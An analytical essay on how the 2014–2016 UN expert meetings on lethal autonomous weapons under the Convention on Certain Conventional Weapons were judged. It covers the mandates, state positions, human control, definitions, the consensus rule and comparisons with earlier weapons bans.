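# How the 2014–2016 UN expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapons were judged

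## What the three meetings were and what they could decide

Lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments met in Geneva to discuss them in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016, under a 1980 treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The 2014 meeting was the first that states had held on the subject anywhere, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2014). The campaign is a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that wants a treaty banning such weapons. At the end of 2016 the parties to the CCW replaced the informal meetings with a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE).

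States have never agreed what counts as a LAWS. Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping the Debate on LAWS at the CCW*, set out the widely differing definitions then in use. The US Department of Defense counted any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further operator input, even if a supervisor could override it. The British defence ministry reserved "autonomous" for machines that understand a situation as well as a human does, and called everything below that level "automated". Some weapons already in service, such as the Phalanx gun system, meet the broader definitions, but no existing weapon meets the British one, and possibly none ever will.

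### The convention and its consensus rule

The CCW is a framework treaty. Its main text sets general terms, and the rules on particular weapons are in protocols attached to it. Davis, Boulanin and colleagues, in *Humanitarian arms control regimes*, list five:

- Protocol I bans weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect in the body.
- Protocol II regulates landmines and booby traps.
- Protocol III limits incendiary weapons.
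- Protocol IV bans blinding lasers.
- Protocol V deals with explosive remnants of war.

The convention had 123 parties in December 2016, though not all of them had accepted every protocol. States can add a weapon to the treaty through a new protocol without reopening the rest, and supporters of a ban hoped for a sixth protocol. The convention and its protocols are part of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires fighting parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm.

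The parties meet once a year, and about every five years they hold a Review Conference to examine the treaty and set future work. They decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no party objects. Angela Kane, who was the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs when the subject came up, thought this rule was part of the CCW's appeal. She wrote in the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) that a majority can carry a decision in the UN General Assembly, whereas a single country can block one in the CCW, and that this feature "was clearly important to Member States".

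The parties can set up two kinds of working body below the annual meetings and Review Conferences. At an informal meeting of experts, specialists speak and participants exchange views. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is formal, and governments do most of the talking. The UN translates its key documents, and the parties can authorize it to negotiate.

### How the subject reached Geneva

Human Rights Watch (2016) recalled that no government or NGO mentioned autonomous weapons at the Fourth Review Conference in 2011. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, presented a report to the Human Rights Council that called for a moratorium on developing autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had started the same year. In November its coordinator, Wareham (2013), spoke to the CCW parties on behalf of 44 organisations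 in 22 countries. In *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots statement*, she asked for a pre-emptive ban and backed the modest mandate then under consideration.

On 11 November 2013, France's ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, who was chairing that year's meeting of the parties, proposed a three-day informal meeting of experts. Gandenberger (2013) describes the negotiations in *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots*. India succeeded in tying the discussion to the "objectives and purposes" of the CCW. Cuba wanted to remove the reference to "emerging technologies", but Israel and the United States refused. China then suggested adding "existing" technologies, also without success. The mandate therefore focused on future weapons, though some delegations wanted it to cover those already in use. The parties extended the meeting to four days and adopted the mandate on 15 November, six months after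 Heyns had spoken.

### Three meetings, fourteen days

Simon-Michel chaired the first meeting, and Michael Biontino, a German ambassador, chaired the other two. The attendance figures below are the campaign's, taken from *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2016) because it has the only count that covers all three years on the same basis.

| Meeting | Chair | Days | States | Invited experts | What it could produce |
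|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–16 May 2014 | Simon-Michel (France) | 4 | 87 | 18 | Chair's report |
| 13–17 April 2015 | Biontino (Germany) | 5 | 90 | 30 | Chair's report |
| 11–15 April 2016 | Biontino (Germany) | 5 | 94 | 34 | Chair's report and, by consensus, recommendations |

*Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* (Morley, 2015) gives a different figure for 2015, 88 countries, but the gap is too small to affect any judgement of the process. The totals include states that had never joined the CCW. Of the 94 states at the 2016 meeting, 82 were parties, one had signed without ratifying and 11 had done neither. Still, two-thirds of the treaty's members came to a meeting that could not bind them, and Wareham called the turnout unusually high for a meeting of this type.

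Each session opened with presentations by invited specialists (lawyers, engineers, philosophers, soldiers). States and NGOs then asked questions or read statements. All 18 experts in 2014 were men. The campaign protested and gave the organisers a binder listing women they might invite, and by 2016, 12 of the 34 experts were women.

The mandate stayed nearly the same for three years. The experts were to "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies in the area of" LAWS. Boulanin pointed out that this did not indicate what the discussions should lead to. The mandate did not mention a treaty, a set of guidelines or a shared definition, and it gave the meeting no power to negotiate. Under the 2015 mandate, reproduced in full by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the chair was to report "under his or her own responsibility" and reflect the discussions objectively. No state had to endorse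 the result, so a phrase in a chair's report is evidence of what the chair heard and does not commit any government.

The mandate did not require the meetings to produce anything, so they could hardly fail to deliver, though they could fail to persuade anyone. This was normal at the CCW, where expert meetings had come before negotiations on other weapons. Anyone who complains that these meetings produced no treaty is therefore criticizing the governments that wrote the mandate.

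### From discussion to a formal group

After the first meeting, the parties ordered a second, one day longer. The argument began in November 2015, when they had to decide what should happen before the Fifth Review Conference, due in December 2016. Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots* (2015) records at least eleven delegations asking for more formal talks before that conference, for instance in a GGE. They included Austria, China, Ireland, the Netherlands, Poland and Switzerland. France and the United States wanted the discussions to continue, with more work on definitions, but did not join the call for a formal group. The United Kingdom doubted that new law was needed at all. Russia objected most flatly, saying it was "premature to step up the mandate" for what it called virtual technology, with no working models.

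The parties settled on a third informal meeting, with one new clause in its mandate. Ravinatha Aryasinha of Sri Lanka, who presided, got them to accept that the experts "may agree by consensus on recommendations for further work", in UNODA's wording. Kane, in her piece for the Carnegie Council, considered this "quite an important next step" by UN standards. The campaign also welcomed the clause, but complained that the mandate as a whole was typical of the CCW's slow pace and low ambition. I think both were right, because the clause let the experts' meeting decide something for the first time, but only what to advise about further meetings.

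On the second morning of the April 2016 meeting, Biontino handed out draft recommendations while NGOs were still making their opening statements and before the sessions on law, ethics and security had begun. Most of the invited experts therefore spoke too late to influence the first draft. Three rounds of off-the-record consultations followed, and states accepted the fourth draft shortly before 6 p.m. on Friday. India, for example, was willing to accept a mention of weapon reviews once the words "in the context of LAWS" were added to it. These reviews are the legal checks on new weapons that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of states.

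Accounts of that week differ on how much resistance a GGE met. Wareham recorded that most states supported it in the opening debate and none spoke against it. Davis and colleagues, whose section on LAWS draws on Boulanin's own observation of the talks, describe contentious bargaining in which China and Russia had the strongest doubts. Both accounts can be true if delegations kept their objections for the closed consultations. Even so, China's position is hard to interpret, since it had asked for more formal talks five months earlier.

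The agreed text was cautious. Under it, the Review Conference "may decide to establish" a Group of Governmental Experts open to all states, which would "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". The group would look for a working definition and consider a long list of legal, ethical and security questions. There had been wide support for about six weeks of meetings over 2017 and 2018, but the text did not set a length. Russia called the recommendations informal and said they did not prejudge the conference's decision.

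By the parties' preparatory meeting, from 31 August to 2 September 2016, few states still had doubts about setting up a GGE. Roele (2016), in *From killer robots to incendiary weapons*, names 27 states that explicitly endorsed a GGE for 2017, including China, France, Israel and the United Kingdom. The United States still thought a formal group premature and preferred more informal talks. Russia again urged caution, arguing that LAWS had no standard definition and were not in operation. By December the United States supported a formal group, and only Russia still had doubts.

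On 16 December 2016 the Review Conference created the GGE, with Amandeep Singh Gill of India as chair. The group was to meet for ten days in 2017, over two sessions, and report to the parties that November. This was twice the time the informal meetings had received each year, but well short of the pace many states had backed in April. The group had no authority to negotiate, although Just Security (2016) pointed out that the earlier GGE that produced Protocol V did.

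The same article is wrong to say that the parties reached consensus only because Russia "abstained". The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) lists the decision as adopted, with no vote, so Russia could not have abstained. Abramson (2017), in *Talks to Explore 'Killer Robots' Ban*, wrote that Russia "ultimately did not block consensus", and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Moving forward in 2016* uses the word "relented". The claim is still right in substance, because Russia had opposed the group all year, could have stopped it by objecting, and chose not to. None of these accounts makes clear why it gave way.

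### Who did the judging

Campaigners wrote much of the commentary on the meetings and judged them against the treaty they wanted. Acheson (2016), in *Need more than “slow but steady” when lives are at stake*, thought the parties had taken "the most minimal steps possible" at their December 2016 conference. Acheson wrote for Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which belongs to the campaign coalition. Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the coalition, was more positive, telling the conference on its first day that there had been "significant progress inside the CCW".

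Officials of states that did not want a treaty, or did not want one yet, judged the meetings instead by how much they improved understanding, so they could count a week of good presentations as a success in itself. Morley reported that Michael Meier, who led the US delegation in 2015, wanted the participants to work on "increasing our understanding" rather than on what the talks might lead to.

The researchers are harder to classify because several of them took part in the meetings. Boulanin, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, was an invited expert in 2016. So were five people from the campaign's member organisations, including Richard Moyes of the British NGO Article 36. Article 36 had introduced the idea of "meaningful human control", which requires a human to keep real control over each use of force. The scholars Heather Roff, Lucy Suchman and Denise Garcia also spoke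 as experts that week, and all three belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, another campaign member. These ties don't make their analysis wrong, but a campaigner and an academic who agree are not always independent of each other. Some of the factual record also comes from the campaign. Boulanin took his attendance figure for 2015 from it, and Davis and colleagues refer readers to Wareham's report for a full review of what states said in 2016.

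## What the discussions achieved and where they repeated themselves

The meetings ran much like a seminar. The third meeting's programme listed four speakers on most panels (UNODA, 2016). Joshua Hughes, a doctoral student who observed in person, wrote for Lancaster University (2016) that states often seemed to give their positions to find out whom they could make deals with later.

Delegations needed to learn about the subject. In his March 2016 stocktaking, Boulanin counted 65 states that had spoken on it since 2013 and found that most governments were still working out their views. He drew on official statements and on interviews that included officials from eleven states. Several other states declined to be interviewed because their positions were at too early a stage.

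There is some evidence that states learned from the discussions. Sayler (2016) noticed in *More of the Same* that no state at the third meeting seemed to equate LAWS with drones, unlike the year before. The Netherlands came to the 2016 meeting with a new policy. It would not support deploying weapons that lack meaningful human control, but it could not support a moratorium either. States also put their intentions on record. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom each said in 2015 that they had no plans ever to acquire fully autonomous weapons, and only Israel and the United States explicitly kept the option open.

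Boulanin found that the states' rival views of 2014 had hardened by the end of the second meeting, and he sorted the states into four groups.

| Group | States Boulanin placed in it | Position by early 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of a ban | Bolivia, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Ghana, Holy See, Pakistan, Palestine, Zimbabwe | Prohibit LAWS |
| Supporters of meaningful human control | Austria, Chile, Croatia, Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Japan, Mexico, Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland | Use the concept as a possible framework for the talks |
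| Established Western military powers | Australia, Canada, France, Israel, United Kingdom, United States | Keep talking at expert level and avoid a rushed decision |
| Other established military powers | Chiefly China, India and Russia | Value autonomy in weapons, but fear an arms race that widens the US lead |

The table names 36 states and omits many of the 65 that had spoken. The campaign's main success came in April 2016, when Algeria, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico and Nicaragua endorsed a ban, raising the number of supporters from nine to 14. Chile and Mexico moved up from the table's second group. No state moved from the third or fourth group, which contained the states most likely to build the weapons.

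### Who put the subject on the agenda

After the first meeting, Sarah Knuckey, a legal adviser to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), wrote in Just Security's *Governments Conclude First (Ever) Debate on Autonomous Weapons* that the subject was "firmly on the international agenda". Reaching Critical Will used nearly the same phrase as a title, *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* (2014). Knuckey also reported that Sierra Leone's delegates called the talks "captivating" and China's called them "thought-provoking".

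Autonomous weapons were already on the agenda before the expert meetings began. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 67 states that had spoken publicly on the subject by April 2016, and 44 of them had first done so in 2013, before any expert had addressed a CCW panel. Another seven first spoke in 2014, fifteen in 2015 and one, the Philippines, in 2016.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has a better claim to credit. Its *Third UN meeting opens April 11* (2016) notes that states agreed the first mandate less than a year after NGOs founded the coalition. Timing alone proves little, but Kane, who had no stake in the campaign's reputation, told the 2015 meeting that civil society had played a "critical role" in driving international attention to the issue, and singled out the campaign.

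Heyns's report gave governments a UN document to respond to, and France brought the subject to the CCW, as Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer stresses in *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (2016). Vilmer took part in the 2016 meeting and had earlier prepared a paper for the French policy planning staff. The meetings themselves deserve more modest credit for keeping governments talking about the subject and giving newcomers a reason to form a view.

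### The spread of "meaningful human control"

The idea of meaningful human control spread more widely at the meetings than any other. In 2014 Germany spoke of an "emerging consensus" that humans should keep meaningful control over targeting decisions. In 2015 Boulanin counted 18 delegations that used the term, though another passage of his paper gives 17. Two-thirds of the states that spoke that year supported human control in some wording, and Russia affirmed for the first time the "unacceptability of losing control". Boulanin also warned that many states had said nothing, and that nobody should take their silence as endorsement. China had made a similar point during the discussions.

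The doubters included several of the strongest military powers:

- France found the concept "too vague". Vilmer also reports its more logical objection, that a weapon under meaningful control would by definition not be autonomous.
- India said in 2015 that its doubts had "deepened" since the first meeting.
- The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", to cover situations in which nobody can intervene directly once the weapon is active.
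- Israel argued that people would exercise judgement when they designed, programmed, tested and chose to use a weapon, so the machine would not really be deciding anything.

Pakistan had doubts from the opposite direction. It wanted a ban, and in 2014 complained that the principle did not go far enough.

A weapon that chooses its own targets can meet the standard if judgement at the design stage is enough, but not if a human must control each attack, as the campaign wanted. The campaign said openly that requiring meaningful human control would have the same result as a ban, which gave any government opposed to a ban a good reason to resist the phrase.

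Hughes doubted that the two were so close. He thought a commander who set the target criteria before a mission, using predictable technology and within a clear chain of accountability, would have meaningful control without pulling the trigger. Article 36 would probably have disagreed, since its requirements, as set out in Acheson's *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons* (2016), include "timely human judgment and action". But they do not specify how much time may pass between the judgement and the attack.

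In 2016 the United Kingdom added a third formula, an "intelligent partnership" between people and computers. Biontino then put "appropriate human involvement" into the recommendations, a phrase Vilmer liked because nobody had used it before. Biontino called it a "rapprochement" between the American and the NGO wording. The adopted sentence describes only "views on" appropriate human involvement as critically important and leaves the involvement itself for further consideration, so it is weaker than it first appears. Sayler still judged the 2016 discussion productive, because it strengthened a general norm that humans should be involved in the use of force. That seems right, although the norm did not yet rule out any particular weapon.

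### What states disclosed about weapon reviews

The discussion of weapon reviews produced the most concrete information. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sent states a questionnaire about their review procedures, and Vilmer lists eleven states that described theirs "for the first time" in 2016: Belgium, Canada, Germany, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States.

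"For the first time" is wrong for at least two of the states, because the campaign's notes show the British and American delegations explaining their reviews in 2015. The total of eleven is also uncertain. The campaign names eight states for 2016, including France, which is not on Vilmer's list, while Just Security's *The International Discussion Continues* (2016) names six. Only Belgium, Israel, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States appear in all three accounts. Any of the lists may be incomplete, and the authors may have differed on what counts as a description.

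Even five detailed accounts were useful, because most countries had no review procedure and would have to create one. China and India were unconvinced, since each state reviews its own weapons without international oversight, and two states could reach opposite conclusions about the same system. India also asked in 2015 at what point a gradual upgrade turns an existing weapon into a new one that needs a review. Vilmer writes that the NGOs "rejoiced" at the new openness, but they did not accept reviews as an answer. Acheson (2016), in *Seeking action on autonomous weapons*, relayed Article 36's argument that decisions with global effects should not rest solely with the states thinking of acquiring the weapons. The ICRC considered reviews necessary but no substitute for the talks in Geneva.

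### The charge of repetition

Before the third meeting, Boulanin warned that the chair would struggle to stop it from repeating the first two. Sayler, of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, concluded afterwards that it had "largely served as a reprise". States had shown little urgency about a working definition and had fallen back on national positions, some of them irreconcilable.

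The Just Security article of 2016 made the same complaint more precisely. It said that Knuckey had identified four issues in 2014 (definitions, human control, accountability and weapon reviews) and that all four were still open two years later. Both writers had attended, and one of them, Chris Ford of the US Naval War College, had spoken on a panel.

They misremembered Knuckey's list. Her four points were the subject's place on the agenda, the need for ethical and political debate, human control, and weapon reviews, so only two match. The underlying observation still holds, because Vilmer independently names the same four topics as unchanged over three years, and Boulanin's account of 2014 covers all of them.

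Although the topics stayed the same, states disclosed more about their weapon reviews each year and refined their positions on human control. The criticism that the discussions repeated themselves applies much better to accountability. In 2014 and 2015, France and Germany feared that nobody might be criminally responsible when an autonomous weapon broke the law, while Ireland and Sweden considered it indisputable that the state using the weapon would be responsible. In 2016, according to Just Security, most states called for "accountability" without elaborating.

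Campaigners objected mainly to the pace. Acheson called the mandate recommended for the GGE "unambitious". PAX's *Ban support grows, process goes slow* (2016) complained of a "lacklustre pace". UNA-UK's *Momentum builds for ban on killer robots, but progress is slow* (2016) welcomed the outcome but said more was needed than two years of exploring "options". UNA-UK also criticized its own government for failing to endorse meaningful human control. Acheson's organisation, PAX and UNA-UK all belonged to the campaign, so the assessments by Sayler and in Just Security, which did not call for a ban, carry more weight here.

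Human Rights Watch (2015) set out the pace campaigners considered proper. It wanted a formal group that would meet for three to four weeks in 2016, a negotiating mandate at the end of that year, and a finished treaty one or two years later. The process was already a year behind this timetable when the third informal meeting opened.

### The dispute over definitions

The argument about definitions is the critics' best example, because it took a different form each year and still produced no definition. In 2014 delegations disagreed about whether to define LAWS yet. The United States thought it "imprudent if not impossible", and France called it premature. The NGOs agreed, as Moyes feared that defining LAWS would narrow the debate to technical matters. China replied that the discussion would have no focus without a clear definition. Germany and France did want to separate autonomous weapons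 from automated ones, which would have kept existing systems such as Phalanx out of the talks. Sweden answered that automation and autonomy lie on a continuum.

In 2015 the disagreement was more about method. France proposed using predictability to distinguish automated weapons, which work in a structured setting and do what their operators expect, from autonomous ones, which adapt to an open setting and may do something unforeseen. The ICRC suggested a "functional approach", which starts from the task handed to the machine. Few people worry about letting a machine navigate. The concern is mostly about letting it select and attack targets, the last two steps in the use of force, after acquiring and tracking them. On this approach, a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself falls within the discussion, however simple its software.

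By 2016 delegates were again asking whether they needed a definition at all, although the programme gave two sessions to finding one. Sayler observed that most states favoured one of two definitions, the demanding British one or a functional one close to the Pentagon's. France, which had considered a definition premature in 2014, now proposed a narrow one that covered only weapons with no link at all to the chain of command. China insisted that "first, we must know what autonomy means", but Canada did not think it useful to debate the meaning of autonomy out of context. Delegates agreed that a final definition was impossible for now and that a provisional one would help, but they did not write one.

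Critics described this as delay for two reasons. First, under the consensus rule, a state that insists on a definition first can hold up everything that comes after it. Second, a demanding definition leaves nothing to regulate. Acheson accused some states of defining the weapons "in a way so futuristic as to be implausible", and pointed to Israel's Harpy drone, which automatically detects and destroys radar emitters, and to the British Taranis, whose tests had included finding and engaging targets autonomously.

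The second reason is stronger. The British delegation said that LAWS "do not exist and may never exist" and that it had no intention of developing them. If the term covers only machines with something like human understanding, that promise restricts Britain very little and leaves open how much autonomy less capable machines may have.

It is harder to show that the definitional argument was a deliberate stalling tactic. France and the United States were both wary of a ban, yet in 2014 they opposed an early definition, as the NGOs did. The campaigners' own proposals were not neutral either. Moyes suggested defining LAWS as weapons "with elements of autonomy operating without meaningful human control", which puts the campaign's objection into the definition. Several states wanted to drop the word "lethal" so that the talks could cover policing. Vilmer saw this as a calculated attempt to move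 the subject towards the Human Rights Council, where a ban might be more likely to succeed. China argued that LAWS could carry nuclear arms and so were not conventional weapons.

Hughes thought the participants mostly understood the working definitions. If he was right, the obstacle was more a disagreement about which weapons to restrict than a lack of understanding, and further expert panels were unlikely to resolve it.

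### Delay or prudence

The simplest defence of the meetings is that fourteen days is very little time for a subject that includes software, targeting law and ethics. However, governments had set that limit themselves.

A second defence is that the weapons did not exist. The campaign lists 16 states that said so in 2016, though Pakistan and ICRAC objected when the first draft of the recommendations called this a "common understanding". Boulanin thought the main obstacle to forming a clear position was that the subject was hypothetical. But states did not have to wait for the weapons to exist before taking a position. Ecuador, Egypt and Mexico were among the 16 and still wanted a ban, and the Holy See argued that prohibitions usually come only after a weapon has caused mass devastation.

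Vilmer made the fullest case for caution. He thought many states sincerely believed it was too early to renounce weapons whose benefits were still unknown, and he called this "just prudence." The Netherlands feared that a moratorium would slow civilian technology without stopping the weapons. France held that autonomous systems might in certain circumstances respect humanitarian law better than people do. Vilmer accepted that treaties usually settle their definitions late, but he thought the precedents were of limited use because earlier bans covered weapons that had existed for decades and had well-known effects. Blinding lasers do not fit this argument well, since Costa Rica cited them in 2016 as a weapon that states had prohibited in advance.

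Vilmer's argument follows the French position closely, and he quotes French statements throughout. It fits France and the Netherlands, which gave reasons for hesitating, better than it fits China and Russia. The campaign complained that China and Russia spent much of the meetings reacting to others without explaining their own position. Boulanin, who was not campaigning for a ban, likewise found that their statements dealt mainly with how the discussion was going. Vilmer himself acknowledges that some of the hesitation was tactical, writing of "certain states' delaying strategies".

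Waiting also had a drawback. Austria warned in April 2016 that technology was outpacing diplomacy. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that ten years later Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador chairing the GGE, was giving much the same warning, and the text under discussion was still non-binding.

### Who was heard

The meetings consisted largely of listening to experts, so they depended heavily on who chose them. Vice's *None of the UN Experts Debating Killer Robots Are Women* reported that Norway and Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, protested against the absence of women on the opening day in 2014. According to ICRAC, the organisers explained that the names states had put forward included no suitable women. Article 36's *Against gender discrimination in global policymaking* (2014) called this "preposterous", since qualified women were speaking at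 the lunchtime side events that same week. Article 36 also began collecting the names of men who would refuse to sit on all-male panels. Eleven months later ten of the 30 experts were women, which weakened the organisers' explanation.

Vilmer complained that the 2016 ethics panel "curiously lacked a single philosopher". The programme largely supports this. It lists Heyns, a scholar from an Israeli law school, a researcher from a French centre for administrative science, and Pablo Kalmanovitz of the Universidad de los Andes, whose discipline it does not give. Wendell Wallach of Yale's bioethics centre spoke that week, but on definitions. In 2014, by contrast, the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that machines cannot make the moral judgements the law requires, while the roboticist Ronald Arkin expected well-designed robots to reduce casualties.

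Vilmer was concerned that the 2016 session shifted from ethics to law, and that speakers appealed to "human dignity" without defining it. He wished someone had asked Heyns whether indiscriminate bombardment by humans really offends dignity less than a precise strike by a machine. The question favours Vilmer's own side, since he describes himself as a consequentialist, but a panel on ethics should have asked it.

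Poorer countries could attend, but at first they contributed less. Bode (2019), in *Norm-making and the Global South*, counted 74 parties that made formal contributions between 2014 and 2019, 39 of them from the Global South. Those 39 were just over half of the South's 72 parties, while about two-thirds of the remaining parties contributed. One of Bode's interviewees recalled that countries in the South initially saw LAWS as a "science fiction issue" that did not affect them directly. Pakistan was the exception, partly because of the drone strikes on its territory.

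Bode nevertheless argues that states of the Global South were helping to make the new norm, a role scholars usually attribute to small Western countries. Participation figures support her argument mainly for the later years. Only five supporters of a ban contributed to the debate in 2014, compared with 18 in 2018, and participation jumped after 2016, when the formal group replaced the expert meetings.

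## The consensus rule and the comparison with earlier weapons treaties

Under the CCW's consensus rule, a state can dislike a text and still let it pass. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported that in April 2016 China was not satisfied with the recommendations but said it could live with them, and that Cuba accepted them as a compromise.

### How an objection changes a text

The consensus rule has most of its effect during drafting. When a delegation objects to part of a proposal, the others cannot outvote it, so the chair looks for wording that both the objector and the original supporters will accept. This wording is usually vaguer, because a government gives up less by accepting a sentence that leaves its position open than one that adopts another government's position. Each further objection leads to another round of redrafting.

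Biontino's first draft in April 2016 called the CCW "the appropriate forum for dealing with issues of LAWS". *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* lists seven states that wanted "an appropriate forum" instead, so as not to exclude others: Algeria, Austria, Brazil, Cuba, Ecuador, Mexico and New Zealand. Vilmer saw this as part of a plan to take the subject out of the CCW, and thought France should watch for "leakage". He had some grounds for suspicion, since Mexico said that week that negotiations "should not necessarily be done through CCW". The adopted text, as the campaign quotes it, continued the talks in the CCW, as France preferred, "while not prejudging discussions in other fora", which left the seven states free to raise the subject elsewhere.

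Under a guiding principle of the GGE, quoted by the United Nations (2019), the CCW "offers an appropriate framework" for the subject. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, cites the word "an" as a sign that the CCW is not the only suitable framework.

Biontino used the same method on the harder question of human control. During the first consultation, the campaign's coordinator had asked states to keep clear language on it. The compromise wording was "appropriate human involvement". "Appropriate" came from the American formula, and the vaguer "involvement" replaced both "control" and "judgment". Vilmer observed that the final text deliberately left the dispute unsettled, which made it acceptable to all sides.

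Small and middle-sized states can therefore also use consensus to avoid commitments, but it does little to help any state get commitments from others. In the dispute over the forum, these states resisted a claim that suited France, but they won only the freedom to use other forums.

### Arguments for and against consensus

Critics say even this protection is unequal. Human Rights Watch argues that a powerful state can block a proposal without hesitation, while a weaker one may hold back for fear of alienating important allies. It quotes Lloyd Axworthy, a former Canadian foreign minister, who said in 2010 that CCW negotiations were "held hostage to the position of the most recalcitrant members". Acheson wrote after the April 2016 meeting that some states, mostly rich and militarily advanced, wanted to slow or prevent progress towards restrictions. Later criticism was harsher. Human Rights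 Watch (2021) reported that Ireland, in a 2021 dispute over incendiary weapons, complained that consensus had handed "the power of veto to a small number of states". In 2022 Reaching Critical Will called consensus "a tool for domination".

This criticism only partly fits the years 2014 to 2016. Of the states that had spoken on the subject by April 2016, 14 supported a ban, so there was no majority for a treaty that the consensus rule could have blocked. The rule did hold back the much larger number of states that wanted a formal group with several weeks of meetings. It caused delay and weaker wording than its critics wanted, but it probably did not prevent a treaty.

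The main argument for consensus is that it keeps the states that can build the weapons involved in the talks. In *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, Meier (2016) told the April meeting that the United States looked forward to continuing the talks. According to Vilmer, however, Russia wanted only a "discussion" and did not rule out withdrawing if the process became too formal. Vilmer also pointed out that none of the 14 supporters of a ban could produce LAWS alone or would be able to in the foreseeable future, while the most powerful of the states that could were opposed. A treaty among the 14 would therefore not have restrained anyone likely to build the weapons.

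Vilmer also predicted that support for a ban would shrink as more countries acquired the technology. That prediction was wrong, at least in the short term, since 30 parties supported a ban by 2020. His point about the leading military powers has proved more accurate.

Human Rights Watch replies that a separate process would be open to every state, and that many users and producers of a weapon do take part. More than half of the countries that stockpiled cluster munitions joined the negotiations on banning them. Human Rights Watch also argues that a treaty can influence states that never join, by stigmatizing the weapon. Although China, Russia and the United States had not joined the landmine treaty, it had 164 parties in 2022, compared with the CCW's 126. Whether a treaty on autonomous weapons would influence the states outside it depends largely on how much they expect to gain from the weapons.

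### Three earlier bans

Blinding lasers are the best evidence that consensus can produce a ban. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) trace the history of that ban from the 1970s, when diplomats first considered these weapons but treated them as a future problem, less urgent than napalm. Sweden and Switzerland decided to pursue a ban in 1986. The ICRC then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 on the technical, medical, psychological and legal questions, and relied more on expertise than on public shaming. The United States moved from opposing a ban to leading support for it.

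The last dispute was over scope. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, while Britain and the United States wanted to ban only weapons designed to blind permanently. The American version prevailed in a closed meeting, so consensus narrowed this text as well, and states adopted it as Protocol IV in October 1995. Rosert and Sauer call the ban preventive but mention that some variants had already appeared on the battlefield.

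The same Review Conference, which ran into 1996, agreed on landmine restrictions that distinguished "dumb" mines from "smart" ones, far short of the ban that the ICRC and a coalition of NGOs wanted. In October 1996, 75 states that favoured a ban met in Ottawa, where Axworthy, then Canada's foreign minister, challenged them to return by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. This began the Ottawa Process, which continued with conferences in Vienna, Bonn, Johannesburg and Brussels. The states finished the text in Oslo in September 1997. Only states that had endorsed the aim of a ban could take full part in the final negotiations, and the others could attend as observers.

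Norway followed this model for cluster munitions. Israel had used them widely in Lebanon in 2006. A few months later, at the CCW's Third Review Conference, several states blocked a proposal to negotiate a protocol, and on the last day Norway announced its own process. Forty-six states endorsed its goal in Oslo in February 2007, and 107 adopted the treaty in Dublin in May 2008.

The table compares these cases with autonomous weapons, drawing on Rosert and Sauer and on Human Rights Watch. The last three entries for autonomous weapons describe the situation in 2020.

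| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | CCW | Ottawa Process | Oslo Process | CCW |
| Decision rule | Consensus | Two-thirds majority available | Two-thirds majority available | Consensus |
| Time taken | Nine years from the 1986 initiative | 14 months from launch to signing | 15 months from first conference to adoption | Talks since 2014, text still non-binding in 2026 |
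| Leading state | Sweden and France, later the United States | Canada | Norway | None |
| Visible victims | Few, but a familiar injury | Many | Many | None |
| Clear category of weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The times are not fully comparable, because those for landmines and cluster munitions start when a state launched a separate process, which built on years of work in the CCW. The landmine ban took five years if counted from 1992, when NGOs launched their campaign.

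Sources also disagree about who led on blinding lasers. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, writes in World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* that the Soviet Union and later Russia drove much of the push for earlier preventive bans, including this one. Rosert and Sauer describe a much smaller Soviet role, a 1989 agreement with the United States to refrain from dangerous military activities such as using these lasers. In both accounts a major military power supported the ban on blinding lasers, whereas no such power has backed a ban on autonomous weapons.

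### Whether the landmine model fits

In Horowitz and Macdonald (2017), in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, two American political scientists give four reasons for the landmine campaign's success:

- It was well led and coordinated, with 600 NGOs in more than 40 countries by 1996.
- It attracted publicity, helped by casualty figures and by Princess Diana.
- It based its case on accepted humanitarian law.
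- UN meetings gave it access to governments.

They thought the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots resembled the landmine campaign in all four respects, but doubted it would get the same result. Governments knew what a landmine was and could agree on a ban before settling the exact definition, whereas they would almost certainly have to define autonomous weapons first. Autonomous weapons had not caused casualties that would shock the public. Newer technology had superseded mines by the 1990s, while autonomous weapons might defend against swarms of missiles or keep working when radio links failed.

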